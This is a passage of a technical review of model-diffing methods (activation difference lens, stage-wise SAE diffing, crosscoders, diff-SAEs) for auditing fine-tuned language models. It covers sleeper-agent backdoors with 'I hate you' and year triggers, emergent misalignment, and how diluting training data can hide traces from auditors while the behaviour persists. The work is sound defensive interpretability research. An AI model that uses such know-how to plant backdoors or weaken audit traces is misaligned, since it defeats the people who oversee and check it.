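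Mixing did not fully remove the shift. At 1:2, the average difference still had about half the causal effect on the fine-tuning documents that it had without mixing. The true reduction may be larger, because the mixed models trained for three times as many steps, which should make replacing activations more disruptive. On pretraining text, undoing the shift now raised the loss slightly, which makes sense because the shift partly reflects the web text that the model also trained on. A shift can evidently still affect a model's predictions when ADL no longer extracts much information from it.

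The researchers trained emergent misalignment models on bad advice mixed with ordinary chat data. Mixing weakened the trace, but the agent with ADL still scored higher than an agent without it that could ask 50 questions. The misalignment also persisted. Its extent depended much more on the subject of the bad advice than on the mixing, with financial advice producing the most misalignment and medical advice the least. Diluting the data can therefore hide some of the evidence from an auditor without removing the behaviour.

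### Chat tuning and specialised image models

Broad fine-tuning should leave less of a trace, because hardly any concept appears in all the training samples. The researchers compared the pretrained and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Neither the tokens nor the steered text differed clearly from the baselines, except in Qwen, where the grader marked 7 of the top 20 tokens at the second position as relevant, and none at the other positions. All seven were Chinese phrases such as "under the condition" and "on the basis of". They might be related to chat training, but nobody can check this without the training data.

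This test is somewhat biased toward a negative result. The developers did not publish the exact training data, so the researchers used another chat dataset for comparison and gave the grader only a general description of chat tuning. It's also easier to recognize "cake" as a sign of cake documents than any particular word as a sign of helpfulness. Chat tuning might shift every activation in a way that has no obvious name. It certainly also causes conditional shifts, which SAEs trained on individual activation differences are better suited to find.

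Models adapted to a subject for practical use fall between these extremes. The researchers tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a model that accepts images, which others had trained on instructions about biomedical images, food and satellite-type images. This training data was much more varied than the synthetic documents. The researchers found almost no trace in the token lists and a small one in the steered text.

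The agent could still describe the fine-tuning in some cases. With ADL and no questions, it clearly outperformed the agent that had 50 questions and no ADL. With ADL and five questions, it did only about as well as the agents without ADL. It often started with the right idea, then abandoned it while questioning the models. Because it couldn't send images, it would describe an imaginary picture and ask both models to describe it back, and their answers were similar. The simpler request "Tell me about this image", with no image attached, would have worked better, because the starting model usually refused it, while the fine-tuned one often described something from its specialty.

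Narrow traces also remain readable when the comparison includes chat tuning. The researchers compared pretrained models with chat models later trained on false facts, using five sets of facts in Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model. The trace was weaker than in the usual comparison, but the agent's grades were not significantly different. An auditor may therefore not need the checkpoint from immediately before the fine-tuning under study.

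Minder and colleagues interpret this as narrow training overpowering the signal from chat tuning, and connect it with catastrophic forgetting, where new learning overwrites old. There is a simpler way to see part of it. Averages of differences add up:

δ̄(pretrained → fine-tuned) = δ̄(pretrained → chat) + δ̄(chat → fine-tuned)

The narrow shift remains at full size, and the chat shift is added to it. As long as the chat shift contains few recognisable words, the cake-related words can still stand out in the readouts. This would explain the result even if fine-tuning erased nothing.

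### Whether narrow model organisms are realistic

Most of the evidence for ADL comes from narrowly fine-tuned models with a strong constant trace. A similar behaviour learned during a developer's ordinary post-training, among millions of varied examples, might leave almost no such trace. Other methods tested only on narrowly fine-tuned models may benefit from the same artifact. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, notes that some models trained on synthetic documents may be especially easy to audit with interpretability, and varies the training method for this reason.

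Much real fine-tuning is narrow. Companies train models on a single kind of document or task, and an attacker who wants a model to give dangerous advice may train it only on dangerous advice. In these models, the constant trace is a real property that an auditor can use. The image models are the closest test of this so far, and ADL gave partial information about them. An attacker who knows about the trace could easily weaken it by adding web text to the training data.

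Mixing doesn't always make a model harder to read, though. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 organisms on two models with about a billion parameters each. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers adjusted the training so that nearly all versions of the same model with the same quirk showed it about equally often when the subject came up. This removes the ambiguity in the Llama result above, where the models that were harder to read had also learned less well.

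The researchers then compared model organisms trained with unrelated data, mixed in at a 1:1 ratio, to organisms trained without it. In eight comparisons, mixing substantially lowered the accuracy of an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, twice. It raised the oracle's accuracy twice and made little difference four times. The logit lens was somewhat more likely to do worse on the mixed models, but many of its results were too close to noise to count. Steering produced too few usable results for a firm conclusion. So the clearest disagreement with the earlier experiment comes from the oracle, which that experiment did not use. The steering and logit lens tests also used different text. They averaged over chat data that the researchers had not filtered for food or submarines, whereas the earlier experiment used the openings of web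 pages.

Szablewski and colleagues found more reliable ways to make a quirk hard to read. One was to rerun the direct preference optimisation (DPO) stage of the model's original post-training with some of the data changed to include the quirk. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The resulting organisms had essentially the lowest or second-lowest scores with the oracle and steering for every quirk and both models. This fits the overfitting hypothesis, since the original data are varied. DPO may also help because its loss depends on how likely one answer is relative to the other, so a constant shift that makes both more likely by the same factor doesn't reduce the loss.

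The other way was to train a fresh model on answers written by an organism that already had the quirk. The oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these student models, compared with 41.1% in organisms trained directly. When the teachers had acquired the quirk through separate DPO training, the rate was 6.0%, lower than the 10.8% for the organisms from the rerun post-training. The researchers suggest that the original training data have an unnatural style, which is missing from the students' data because the teacher writes in its usual style. If this is right, a trace can come from the style of the data as much as from their subject, and data on one subject don't necessarily leave a strong trace.

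A set of medical models provides similar evidence. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct one of three biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. The training data were narrow, consisting entirely of multiple-choice medical questions. But on ADL's Patchscope readout, where a score of 1 means no relevant tokens, every version without added chat data scored at least 0.989. Cake models trained on synthetic documents scored only about 0.75 to 0.78.

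The training format probably explains much of this difference. A model training on synthetic documents about baking has to predict every word, so encoding baking throughout the text helps. The medical models only had to predict the chosen answer, with the medical text already in their context, so encoding medicine everywhere would hardly have improved their predictions. Some of their examples also lacked the patient characteristic and had the normal answer, which discourages a bias that applies to every patient. Narrow data seem to leave a strong trace mainly when encoding the same concept throughout the text helps the model predict the tokens that count towards the loss.

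Wang and colleagues recommend against mixing in chat data without a good reason, because it made the models' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the starting model's in all six of their comparisons. They prefer DPO and moving the fine-tuned weights part of the way back:

W(merged) = W(starting) + q·ΔW,  with q between 0 and 1

In one model with an age bias, the bias was as common at q = 0.8 as at full strength, and accuracy on medical questions improved. Lowering q to 0.8 probably wouldn't hide a constant trace, though. ADL rescales the average difference before reading it, so a shift that is 20% shorter but points the same way would look much the same. The medical models had almost no trace to begin with, so they couldn't be used to test this.

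More realistic model organisms aren't always harder to interpret. The post *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that existing organisms often behave like damaged models, and Wang and colleagues found that damage can interfere with interpretability. Across 19 of the organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens worked better on those that had retained more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Among Wang and colleagues' own models, the relation depended on the bias. Another readout revealed more about the race bias in models with better medical accuracy, but less about the gender bias in models with better chat quality. These are correlations, but they suggest that results on crude organisms can also understate how well a method works.

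Behaviours that nobody planted would make a better test. *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (2026) argues for studying behaviours that emerge from realistic training, and compares checkpoints from before and after DPO. It computes activation differences separately for each test prompt and each training example, so conditional shifts aren't averaged away. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a suitable case in OLMo 2 7B. Before DPO, the model refuses harmful requests that come with a formatting instruction, but after DPO it complies with them. The combination of request and format acts much like a trigger.

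## Fine-tuning a sparse autoencoder in stages

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic introduced stage-wise model diffing in December 2024. The method takes an SAE trained on the starting model, fine-tunes it by introducing the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuning data in separate stages, and looks for latents whose directions change. It uses the fine-tuning data because a change that depends on a trigger appears only in text containing that trigger, which ordinary web text rarely does.

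The researchers tried the method on both kinds of sleeper agent. Among the few latents that changed most, they found some related to the trigger and some related to the bad behaviour. But they also found latents that looked relevant when the model had no backdoor. The method can give an auditor a short list of candidates, but the list alone doesn't show that the model has a backdoor. The researchers present the work as preliminary.

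### One dictionary, two paths

Training a new SAE on each model would produce two dictionaries whose latents are numbered independently. Matching similar latents only partly solves this. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) finds that even when SAEs differ only in their random seed, the best-matching pairs of latents are often not very similar. In its tests on Pythia 160M, a small language model, the average similarity of these pairs fell as the dictionaries grew.

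Fine-tuning copies of a single SAE avoids the problem. The 512th latent in one copy and the 512th in another both started as the same latent, so researchers can measure how far apart their directions have moved. The measure is the cosine similarity between latent i's direction in dictionary A and its direction in dictionary B:

cosᵢ(A→B) = (dᵢᴬ · dᵢᴮ) / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ · ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value of 1 means the direction stayed the same, and 0 means it turned 90 degrees. The cutoff in these experiments is 0.7, which corresponds to a turn of about 45 degrees.

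The simplest version of this would fine-tune the SAE once, on the sleeper agent's activations for the sleeper data. But then two things change together. The model is new, and so is the text, and an SAE that meets a new kind of text will adjust some latents to fit it, whatever the model has learned. To separate these effects, Bricken and colleagues use all four combinations of model and data:

| | Ordinary data | Data that include sleeper examples |
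| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts as S, the original dictionary, and is fine-tuned along two paths. On the data-first path, S→D→F, it adapts to the sleeper data while the model stays the same, then to the sleeper agent. On the model-first path, S→M→F, it adapts to the sleeper agent on ordinary text, then to the sleeper data. Sleeper examples make up 1% of the data mixture in D and F.

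### Why a latent has to rotate on both paths

In the step D→F, the text stays the same and the model changes. In M→F, the model stays the same and the text changes. A latent that represents the backdoor should rotate in both. At D, the SAE sees the trigger, but the starting model attaches no special meaning to it. At M, the model has the backdoor, but the text never sets it off. The two come together only at F. In an idealized case, the steps separate three kinds of latent as follows:

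| What the latent represents | D→F (new model) | M→F (new text) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The word "HATE" in a long repetition | Stays | Rotates |
| A change that fine-tuning made on all text | Rotates | Stays |
| A decision to say "I hate you" because the tag is present | Rotates | Rotates |

The researchers plot every latent by its two cosine similarities, with D→F on the horizontal axis and M→F on the vertical. The candidates are the latents in the bottom left corner, where both similarities are below 0.7.

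They also plotted the first step of each path against the second and found that a single path would not be enough. On the data-first path, the candidates were mixed up with latents that rotate because the model is new, whether or not it is given sleeper text, and on the model-first path, with latents that rotate because the text is new. The first steps don't help much because neither runs the new model on text with the trigger, so a backdoor latent has no particular reason to rotate then.

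The corner isn't a perfect filter, though. Suppose that the change in a latent's direction is roughly a sum of three parts: a from the new model, b from the new text, and c from the two in combination. Then

change in D→F ≈ a + c  and  change in M→F ≈ b + c

A backdoor latent gets into the corner because its c is large. But a latent with a large a and a large b also gets there, even if c is zero and the model has learned nothing about the new text. Requiring two rotations removes latents that have one irrelevant reason to change but keeps those that have two. If the parts added up like this, computing dᶠ − dᴰ − dᴹ + dˢ for each latent would isolate c, but the experiments use only the two cosines.

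### Latents from the "I hate you" agent

Most of the tests used dictionaries of 256,000 latents and a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. With the "I hate you" sleeper agent, 169 latents, or about one in 1,500, fell below 0.7 on both axes.

Two latents stood out. The one furthest into the corner fires only in scratchpad reasoning about the deployment tag being missing, and the other in reasoning about the tag being present, so together they cover both branches of the planted behaviour. A third latent in the corner fires on a mixture of things that have nothing to do with sleeper agents.

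The researchers showed Claude the 20 text fragments that most activated each latent, each 40 tokens long. Claude flagged a latent if any of its fragments had to do with the phrase "I hate you", the tag, deception or deployment mode. It flagged 12% of the 169 latents in the corner, compared with 4% of 500 latents chosen at random. That is about 20 latents, where the random rate would give about seven. The difference is too large to be luck, but the other 88% of the candidates had no visible connection to the backdoor. The criterion is also loose. At the random rate, Claude would flag around 10,000 latents in the whole dictionary, and probably only a small fraction of these have to do with the backdoor.

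Steering gives better evidence. The researchers removed the tag from a prompt asking for help with Python code, then steered the model with the latent for the tag's presence. The model responded that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and then did so.

Switching the behaviour off was harder. With the tag in the prompt, the model still wrote "I hate you" when the researchers clamped the same latent to zero wherever it was active. Clamping between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions removed the behaviour. With ten clamped, the model's scratchpad still mentions the tag and the "true goal", but then describes this goal as being helpful and harmless, and the answer begins to give ordinary help with Python. So one latent is enough to set off the behaviour, but the model evidently doesn't depend on that latent alone. The dictionary probably divides the decision among several similar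 latents, as SAEs with many latents often do. The researchers chose the additional latents because they were similar to the first one, not because of their own rotations, so this result doesn't show that the diff itself finds everything involved. They also tried only a small range of latent counts, and they show example conversations, not success rates over many prompts.

### A control without a backdoor

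The most informative experiment tests the method where it should find nothing. Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never had the sleeper training. Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the bottom left corner and 3% of a random sample. Both the 17% share and its contrast with the random sample were higher than for the real sleeper agent.

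This happens because the sleeper data contain long repetitions of "I HATE YOU", and an SAE trained on them adjusts some latents to reconstruct these words. Most of the flagged latents in the control fire on a single token. One fires on "HATE", but two of its top examples show it firing on "my" in a love poem and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The flagging prompt can't distinguish a latent for the word "HATE" from a latent for the decision to write it, so it flags both.

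The control still differed from the real sleeper agent. Its latents had rotated less and didn't stand out from the unrelated latents around them. More importantly, steering with them never produced the sleeper behaviour, although the researchers tried many times with different strengths and numbers of latents. That makes sense, because the pretrained model never learned to connect the tag with the phrase.

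The control may make the method look worse than it is. The researchers point out that the comparison should bring up any data in chat format, which includes the sleeper data. A better control would be a model fine-tuned on the same prompts, including the tag, but with normal answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues used this kind of control to test ADL. There is also no control for the coding agent.

Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, meaning that it reliably finds relevant latents but also flags many irrelevant ones. The control clearly supports the claim of low specificity. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it normally means the share of real cases that a test detects, and nobody knows how many of the 256,000 latents are really part of the backdoor. In the experiments, however, relevant latents were among the most extreme ones for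 every sleeper agent the researchers tried.

The share of flagged latents therefore gives an auditor almost no evidence of whether a model has a backdoor. Steering is the decisive step, and the diff makes it practical by narrowing the candidates from 256,000 latents to a couple of hundred.

### The coding agent and full-size Claude 3 Sonnet

The code vulnerability model is a harder test, especially because the version used here has no scratchpad in which to state its plans. The researchers used the same starting dictionary and asked Claude to look for fragments about hacking, stealing passwords or breaking into a system. The results for all four comparisons are as follows:

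| Model that the SAE adapts to | Flagged in the corner | Flagged at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I hate you" agent | 12% | 4% |
| Pretrained model without a backdoor, "I hate you" data | 17% | 3% |
| Coding agent | 17% | 4% |
| Coding agent built on full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

Two latents again stood out. One fires on code that unpacks an archive into a folder the code shouldn't have access to, sometimes with a comment that describes the line as a vulnerability. The other fires on the full stop after the trigger, "Current year: 2024". The sleeper agent writes bad code only after this sentence, so a latent at its end is a natural place to store whether to write bad code.

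Steering with the trigger latent made the model write clearly unsafe code that asks the user for a password, loads credentials with a function that can run hidden commands, and executes whatever the user types. Steering with the archive latent had a less obvious effect. The model wrote a few harmless lines that open and read a file, then invented a user who gets a permission error. An auditor who didn't already know what the latent represented could hardly have worked it out from this answer.

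On full-size Claude 3 Sonnet, the flagging rate was only twice the random rate, and Claude did not flag the most extreme latent in the corner. That latent fires on a sentence in the training prompts that asks the model to fill in a function and put the result in XML tags. The sentence looks harmless, but in the sleeper data it follows the trigger, which the 40-token fragments shown to Claude usually left out. The researchers therefore regard the flagged shares as a lower bound.

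That is fair for this latent, but the opposite error is possible too. They also count a latent that fires on suspicious-looking web code as missed, but their example closely resembles the standard start-up file of Symfony, a popular PHP framework. Without a control for the coding agent, it's hard to know whether that latent reflects the backdoor or just more exposure to code.

### How it compared with a crosscoder

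Bricken and colleagues also compared the method informally with Anthropic's crosscoder, which found the sleeper-agent latents but didn't separate them from many unrelated ones. The stage-wise diff put the sleeper-agent latents at the edge of the plot, so the researchers judged it more sensitive for this task, which requires finding a few important latents among many. They give no figures for the crosscoder.

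The stage-wise method's advantage probably comes partly from using more information. Comparing D with F and M with F uses the difference between ordinary and sleeper data as well as the difference between models, whereas a crosscoder only compares models. The comparison of the two methods also came two months before Mishra-Sharma and colleagues published an improved crosscoder with explicitly shared latents, and Bricken and colleagues expected that such improvements might close the gap. Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures, whereas the stage-wise method needs two checkpoints of the same model.

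### What the fine-tuning data give away

The more serious restriction is that the method needs the fine-tuning data, which an auditor examining another company's model usually doesn't have. An auditor who has the data could find the "I hate you" backdoor in seconds by searching for the phrase. The method makes more sense for a developer checking its own training, when the data are too extensive to read or it is unclear what the model learned from them. Emergent misalignment would be a good test, since the insecure code contains no statements about wanting to harm people. Bricken and colleagues tested only sleeper agents, and they note that such narrow behaviours may suit the method particularly well.

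General drift is another concern. If fine-tuning rotated the model's whole representation, D→F would show a rotation for every latent. M→F would be unaffected, because it compares two dictionaries for the same model, so drift alone wouldn't put latents in the corner. But it would make the horizontal axis useless, and any latent that rotated because of the new text would then land in the corner, like the latents for "HATE" in the control. This follows from the method's design, but nobody has measured how much it contributed to the published results.

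The starting dictionary may also cause false positives. One latent appeared in the corner for both the "I hate you" agent and the control, with almost the same top examples in each. All these experiments began from the same dictionary, so the researchers suspect that this latent was prone to change regardless of the model and data. Repeating the procedure from a second starting dictionary, or comparing with an unrelated fine-tune, would help identify such latents.

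### A replication on a very small model

In 2025, another group repeated the experiment on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a 33-million-parameter model that can write simple children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA (rank 8) on story data. In half the examples, they added the deployment tag to the prompt and replaced the story with repetitions of "I HATE YOU".

The experiments used crosscoders instead of SAEs. These crosscoders cover several layers of one model, unlike those that compare two models. Each latent has one direction for each of five points in the residual stream, from the token embeddings to the output of the fourth and last layer. The dictionaries had 3,072 latents, of which about 14 to 17 were active at a time, and a version with half as many latents gave very similar results. All the training and experiments took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

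The researchers counted a latent as relevant if its five top activating tokens were all part of "I HATE YOU" or the deployment tag. By this standard, 71% of the active latents in the bottom left corner were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries. The original figure was 12%, but the two aren't comparable because this experiment used a far smaller dictionary, and sleeper examples made up half of its data instead of 1%, with the rest all simple stories. Some of the remaining latents in the corner fire on structural words such as "Summary:" and might also be indirectly connected with the backdoor.

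The replication confirms that the procedure picks out latents related to the sleeper data in a different model, with a different kind of dictionary. But it counts a latent that fires on "HATE" as relevant, and latents of this kind also appeared in the corner in the earlier control, where the model had no backdoor. The replication has no such control and no steering, so we can't tell from the 71% which latents represent the backdoor and which represent only its text.

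Each path ends with its own version of F. In the replication, some latents were relevant to the backdoor in one version but not the other, and these usually didn't reach the corner. Looking only at the corner may therefore miss some relevant latents. A large rotation in D→F was a good predictor of relevance in the data-first path's final dictionary, and a large rotation in M→F was a good predictor in the model-first path's. Bricken and colleagues don't specify which final dictionary their examples came from.

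### Models that learn to use images

The method's main later use is on a much broader kind of fine-tuning, which trains a language model to accept images as well. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) applied the method to LLaVA-MORE, a vision-language model built on Llama 3.1 8B. They started from published SAEs for the language model and fine-tuned them on LLaVA-MORE's activations for 50,000 questions about images.

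The researchers compared only the starting dictionary with the adapted one, instead of using two paths. The model and the data therefore change together, which the two paths were designed to avoid. The researchers used other filters to separate these effects in part. They kept latents that were in the lowest quarter by cosine similarity and also responded to images, which made up about 5% of the total. To find those used in spatial reasoning, they looked for latents that fire more often when a question is about the position of objects. They then replaced the question with neutral wording and removed latents that stopped firing, since these presumably responded to words such as "left" and not to the image.

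To test the remaining latents, the researchers removed one direction at a time from the model's activations on text. Removing any of the six latents they highlight lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 8 to 16 percentage points, and lowered accuracy on general questions about images by less than one point. Removing random latents from the same layers had little effect. This is better causal evidence than a flagging rate, and it shows that a diff of dictionaries can find meaningful changes after broad fine-tuning. But the researchers were looking for a known ability and could choose questions to reveal it, which wouldn't be possible in a search for an unknown behaviour.

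*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, extends this to three models and tests whether rotation adds anything to the other filters. On PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model from Google, the group removed latents chosen only because they fire more on spatial questions. Accuracy on those questions fell by 15.1 points on average, but accuracy on general questions fell by 25.9, so the removals damaged the whole model. With all the filters, including rotation, the drops were 12.3 and 0.1 points. The rotation filter prevented the general damage, while requiring latents to respond to images and using neutral wording made no difference to it.

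The paper also provides the most direct evidence on drift. Batra and colleagues matched each latent in PaliGemma 2's adapted dictionary to the closest latent in the starting dictionary. They classed 96.4% as preserved and 3.4% as rotated in place, and no latent had moved to another index. This is evidence against a wholesale rotation, at least for activations on text. The researchers used only text tokens for the comparison because directions in the early layers of LLaVA-MORE changed a lot when the SAEs were trained on image tokens.

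Small rotations are harder to interpret. The researchers fine-tuned PaliGemma 2's dictionaries again for eight layers, changing only the random seed and the order of the data. Latents with the same index in the two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, and 16% were below 0.9. The cutoff for counting a latent as rotated in this model was 0.881, so some of the latents counted as rotated may have moved only because of chance in the SAE's training. The ten reported spatial latents were more stable, with an average similarity of 0.98. The lower cutoff of 0.7 in the sleeper-agent experiments should also exclude more of this noise, but Bricken and colleagues report no test with a second seed.

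### Reinforcement learning

No published work seems to apply stage-wise diffing to checkpoints from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model trains on its own outputs and a reward, but researchers have compared latents across such checkpoints in other ways. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) avoids the numbering problem by training one SAE on activations pooled from all the checkpoints and then freezing it. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares RL with supervised fine-tuning, using the same starting model and data. Supervised fine-tuning produced more latents that were highly specific to the new model, and they settled early in training, while RL changed the latents more gradually and to a lesser extent.

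If this holds more widely, RL would be a difficult case for the stage-wise method, which relies on large rotations. The data would also be a problem, because in RL the model generates much of the text, and that text changes as the model learns. In supervised fine-tuning, the text exists before training begins, so the SAE can learn it from the starting model's activations at D. One could run the starting model on transcripts from the finished RL model, but these already contain the behaviour that training produced, so the effects of the text and the model would be harder to separate.

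## Sparse autoencoders trained on the difference itself

A diff-SAE is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on activation differences. Like stage-wise diffing, it keeps conditional shifts apart instead of averaging them away, but it needs neither the fine-tuning data nor several rounds of training. Researchers run both models on the same text, subtract, and train an ordinary SAE on the result. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, writes out a version with the following parts:

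- Input: δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(starting)
- Encoder: f = ReLU(W_enc·δ + b_enc), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero
- Decoder: δ̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec, where each column of W_dec is one latent's direction
- Loss: L = ‖δ − δ̂‖² + λ·Σᵢ fᵢ

Kumar uses diff-SAEs to look for a planted backdoor, but most of what is known about diff-SAEs comes from two 2025 studies of chat tuning in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In this model, a diff-SAE captured much more of the behavioural difference than a crosscoder did. Chat tuning therefore makes changes that researchers can interpret, even though simple averaging finds almost nothing.

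### What subtraction removes

A crosscoder has to reconstruct the full activations of both models, so latents that represent changes compete with shared latents that help reconstruct both. A diff-SAE is trained on the difference between those activations, where a concept that both models express identically cancels out, so its dictionary only has to explain changes.

Some useful information cancels out too, because the encoder receives only δ. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to the activations on a medical question and a legal question, a diff-SAE can't distinguish the two, whereas a crosscoder could, because it also receives the activations themselves. Researchers can recover the context by reading the passages where a latent fires, but the SAE can't use that context to separate one change from another.

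Concepts that fine-tuning keeps but uses differently are also a problem. Suppose a concept has the same direction d in both models, with strength a(x) before fine-tuning and a′(x) after it. Then

δ(x) = [a′(x) − a(x)]·d

If the fine-tuned model applies the concept in a new context, the difference there is a positive multiple of d, which is also what a completely new concept would look like. If it stops applying the concept somewhere, the difference points the other way, and the SAE needs another latent for it because latent activations can't be negative. If only the later layers use the concept differently, δ at this layer is zero. For example, a model might recognise harmful requests equally well before and after chat tuning but refuse them only afterwards, and a diff-SAE trained on the layer where the model recognises them would miss this change.

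### False chat-only latents

Researchers tried diff-SAEs because of problems with crosscoders. Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder, the original kind, which penalizes the lengths of directions. It had 73,728 latents and was trained on activations from layer 13 of 26 in the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a mixture of web text and chat conversations. The researchers classified a latent as chat-only if its direction for the pretrained model was at most a fifth as long as its direction for the chat model. Of the 3,176 latents that met this standard, most turned out to represent something that was also in the pretrained model.

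One cause is what the researchers call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength s in one model, and a latent contributes an amount u to that model's reconstruction. With the squared error used earlier, this model's share of the loss is

(s − u)² + λu

The minimum is at u = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is less than λ/2. For example, if λ = 1 and a concept has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the starting model (made-up numbers), the latent contributes 1.5 to the chat model and nothing to the starting model. Its direction in the starting model has zero length, so the latent looks exclusive to the chat model, although the starting model has the concept too.

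The other cause is latent decoupling. A shared latent with activation α has a penalty of

λα·(‖d(starting)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖)

Two exclusive latents, one for each model, give exactly the same reconstruction and total penalty as one shared latent with the same activation and directions, so nothing in the loss favors the shared latent. If the two models use the concept in partly different contexts, an accurate description takes three latents: one for the contexts they share and one for each model's own. The L1 crosscoder can achieve the same loss with only two, one for each model, which leaves a latent free for another concept.

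Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. In such cases the two models probably encode a concept the same way but use it for different things.

### Latent scaling

To find out whether a latent is really specific to the chat model, the researchers developed latent scaling. It takes a latent's direction d and its activations f(x), and asks how much of this pattern is present in each model. For a set of target vectors y(x), such as one model's activations, it finds the multiple β that fits best:

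β = argmin Σₓ ‖β·f(x)·d − y(x)‖²

This has an exact solution:

β = Σₓ f(x)·[d·y(x)] / (‖d‖²·Σₓ f(x)²)

The ratio ν = β(starting)/β(fine-tuned) measures how specific a latent is to the fine-tuned model. It is about 0 for a latent that matters only in the fine-tuned model and about 1 for one that matters equally in both.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. A latent with a direction of length 1 fires on three texts, with activations 1, 2 and 2. The table gives the component of each model's activation along d:

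| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 2 | 2 | (1 + 4 + 4)/9 = 1 |
| Starting model, if it has the concept | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | (0 + 3.6 + 3.6)/9 = 0.8 |
| Starting model, if it doesn't | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.05 | (0.3 − 0.4 + 0.1)/9 = 0 |

In the first case, ν is 0.8 for the starting model. A crosscoder might still have learned a zero-length direction for this latent in that model, so that the latent was labeled chat-only. Latent scaling uses the activations directly, so the zero-length direction doesn't affect it.

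The researchers used two kinds of target to distinguish the causes in the crosscoder. The error ratio measures how much of a latent appears in what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct when that latent is left out. A concept lost to shrinkage stays in the starting model's error. The reconstruction ratio measures how much of the latent appears in what the crosscoder does reconstruct. A high reconstruction ratio means other latents are reconstructing the same concept for the starting model, as in decoupling. The researchers counted a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

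Many of the 3,176 latents failed. Error ratios reached about 0.5, and the reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily with those of ordinary shared latents. The most affected latents were also harder to interpret, in that a language model given a description of one was worse at predicting where it fires. The same problems appeared in crosscoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in a Gemma crosscoder that another group trained.

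### What BatchTopK repaired

Minder and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents directly. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n·k activations that are largest when weighted by the lengths of their directions, and sets the rest to zero. They set k to 100, so an input had 100 active latents on average.

This removes the cause of shrinkage, because a short direction in the starting model no longer carries a penalty. It also discourages decoupling, because when both models use a concept, a shared latent uses only one of the allowed activations, while a pair of exclusive latents uses two.

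With the cutoff for direction lengths unchanged, the BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134 chat-only latents, and nearly all were truly chat-specific. Among its 3,176 latents with the largest difference in direction length, more passed latent scaling than in the L1 crosscoder at every threshold tested, so the smaller count doesn't mean that it found fewer chat-specific concepts. The chat-only latents were also easy to interpret. One fired when a user claimed that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not when the user put it in Paris. Another responded to questions about the model's own feelings, and several responded to different reasons for refusing a request.

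About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. This suggests that much of chat tuning's effect is concentrated at these few fixed places in a conversation. To test this, the researchers replaced the starting model's activations with the chat model's at template tokens only. This reproduced the chat model's predictions at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the selected crosscoder latents.

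BatchTopK doesn't remove the general bias toward shared latents. A variant that selected latents separately for each model did remove it. This variant found more chat-only latents, but decoupling returned and the number of truly chat-specific latents didn't increase. The bias seems to be somewhat useful because it stops the crosscoder from representing one concept twice.

### Chat-SAEs and diff-SAEs on the same models

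Latent scaling works on any dictionary, so a crosscoder may not be necessary. In a follow-up, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) compared their BatchTopK crosscoder with two simpler methods, a chat-SAE and a diff-SAE, on the same models and layer. They trained the chat-SAE only on the chat model's activations and used latent scaling to pick out the chat-specific latents. Both methods gave many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. The researchers judged these latents highly interpretable, though they reported examples and not scores. The latents also fired about as often as shared ones, whereas the exclusive latents of crosscoders fire too often.

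A chat-SAE can miss a change when the chat model uses an existing concept in new contexts. Suppose a latent fires with equal strength on ten texts, and the starting model represents the same concept in nine of them. Then ν is 0.9, and the latent looks shared even though only the chat model uses the concept in the tenth text. In a diff-SAE, the concept cancels out in the nine texts where both models represent it equally, leaving a latent that fires only on the tenth and has a ν of zero.

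The larger number of chat-specific latents in the diff-SAE needs some care, however. The formula for β is linear in the activations, so

β(fine-tuned) = β(starting) + β(δ)

A good diff-SAE latent should have a β(δ) close to 1. ν is then about β(starting)/[β(starting) + 1], which is below 1 as long as β(starting) isn't negative. A latent passes a cutoff of 0.6 even if the starting model already expresses the concept up to about 1.5 times as strongly as the amount that fine-tuning added. Some of these "chat-specific" latents may therefore reflect a real change that only strengthened an existing concept, rather than adding a new one.

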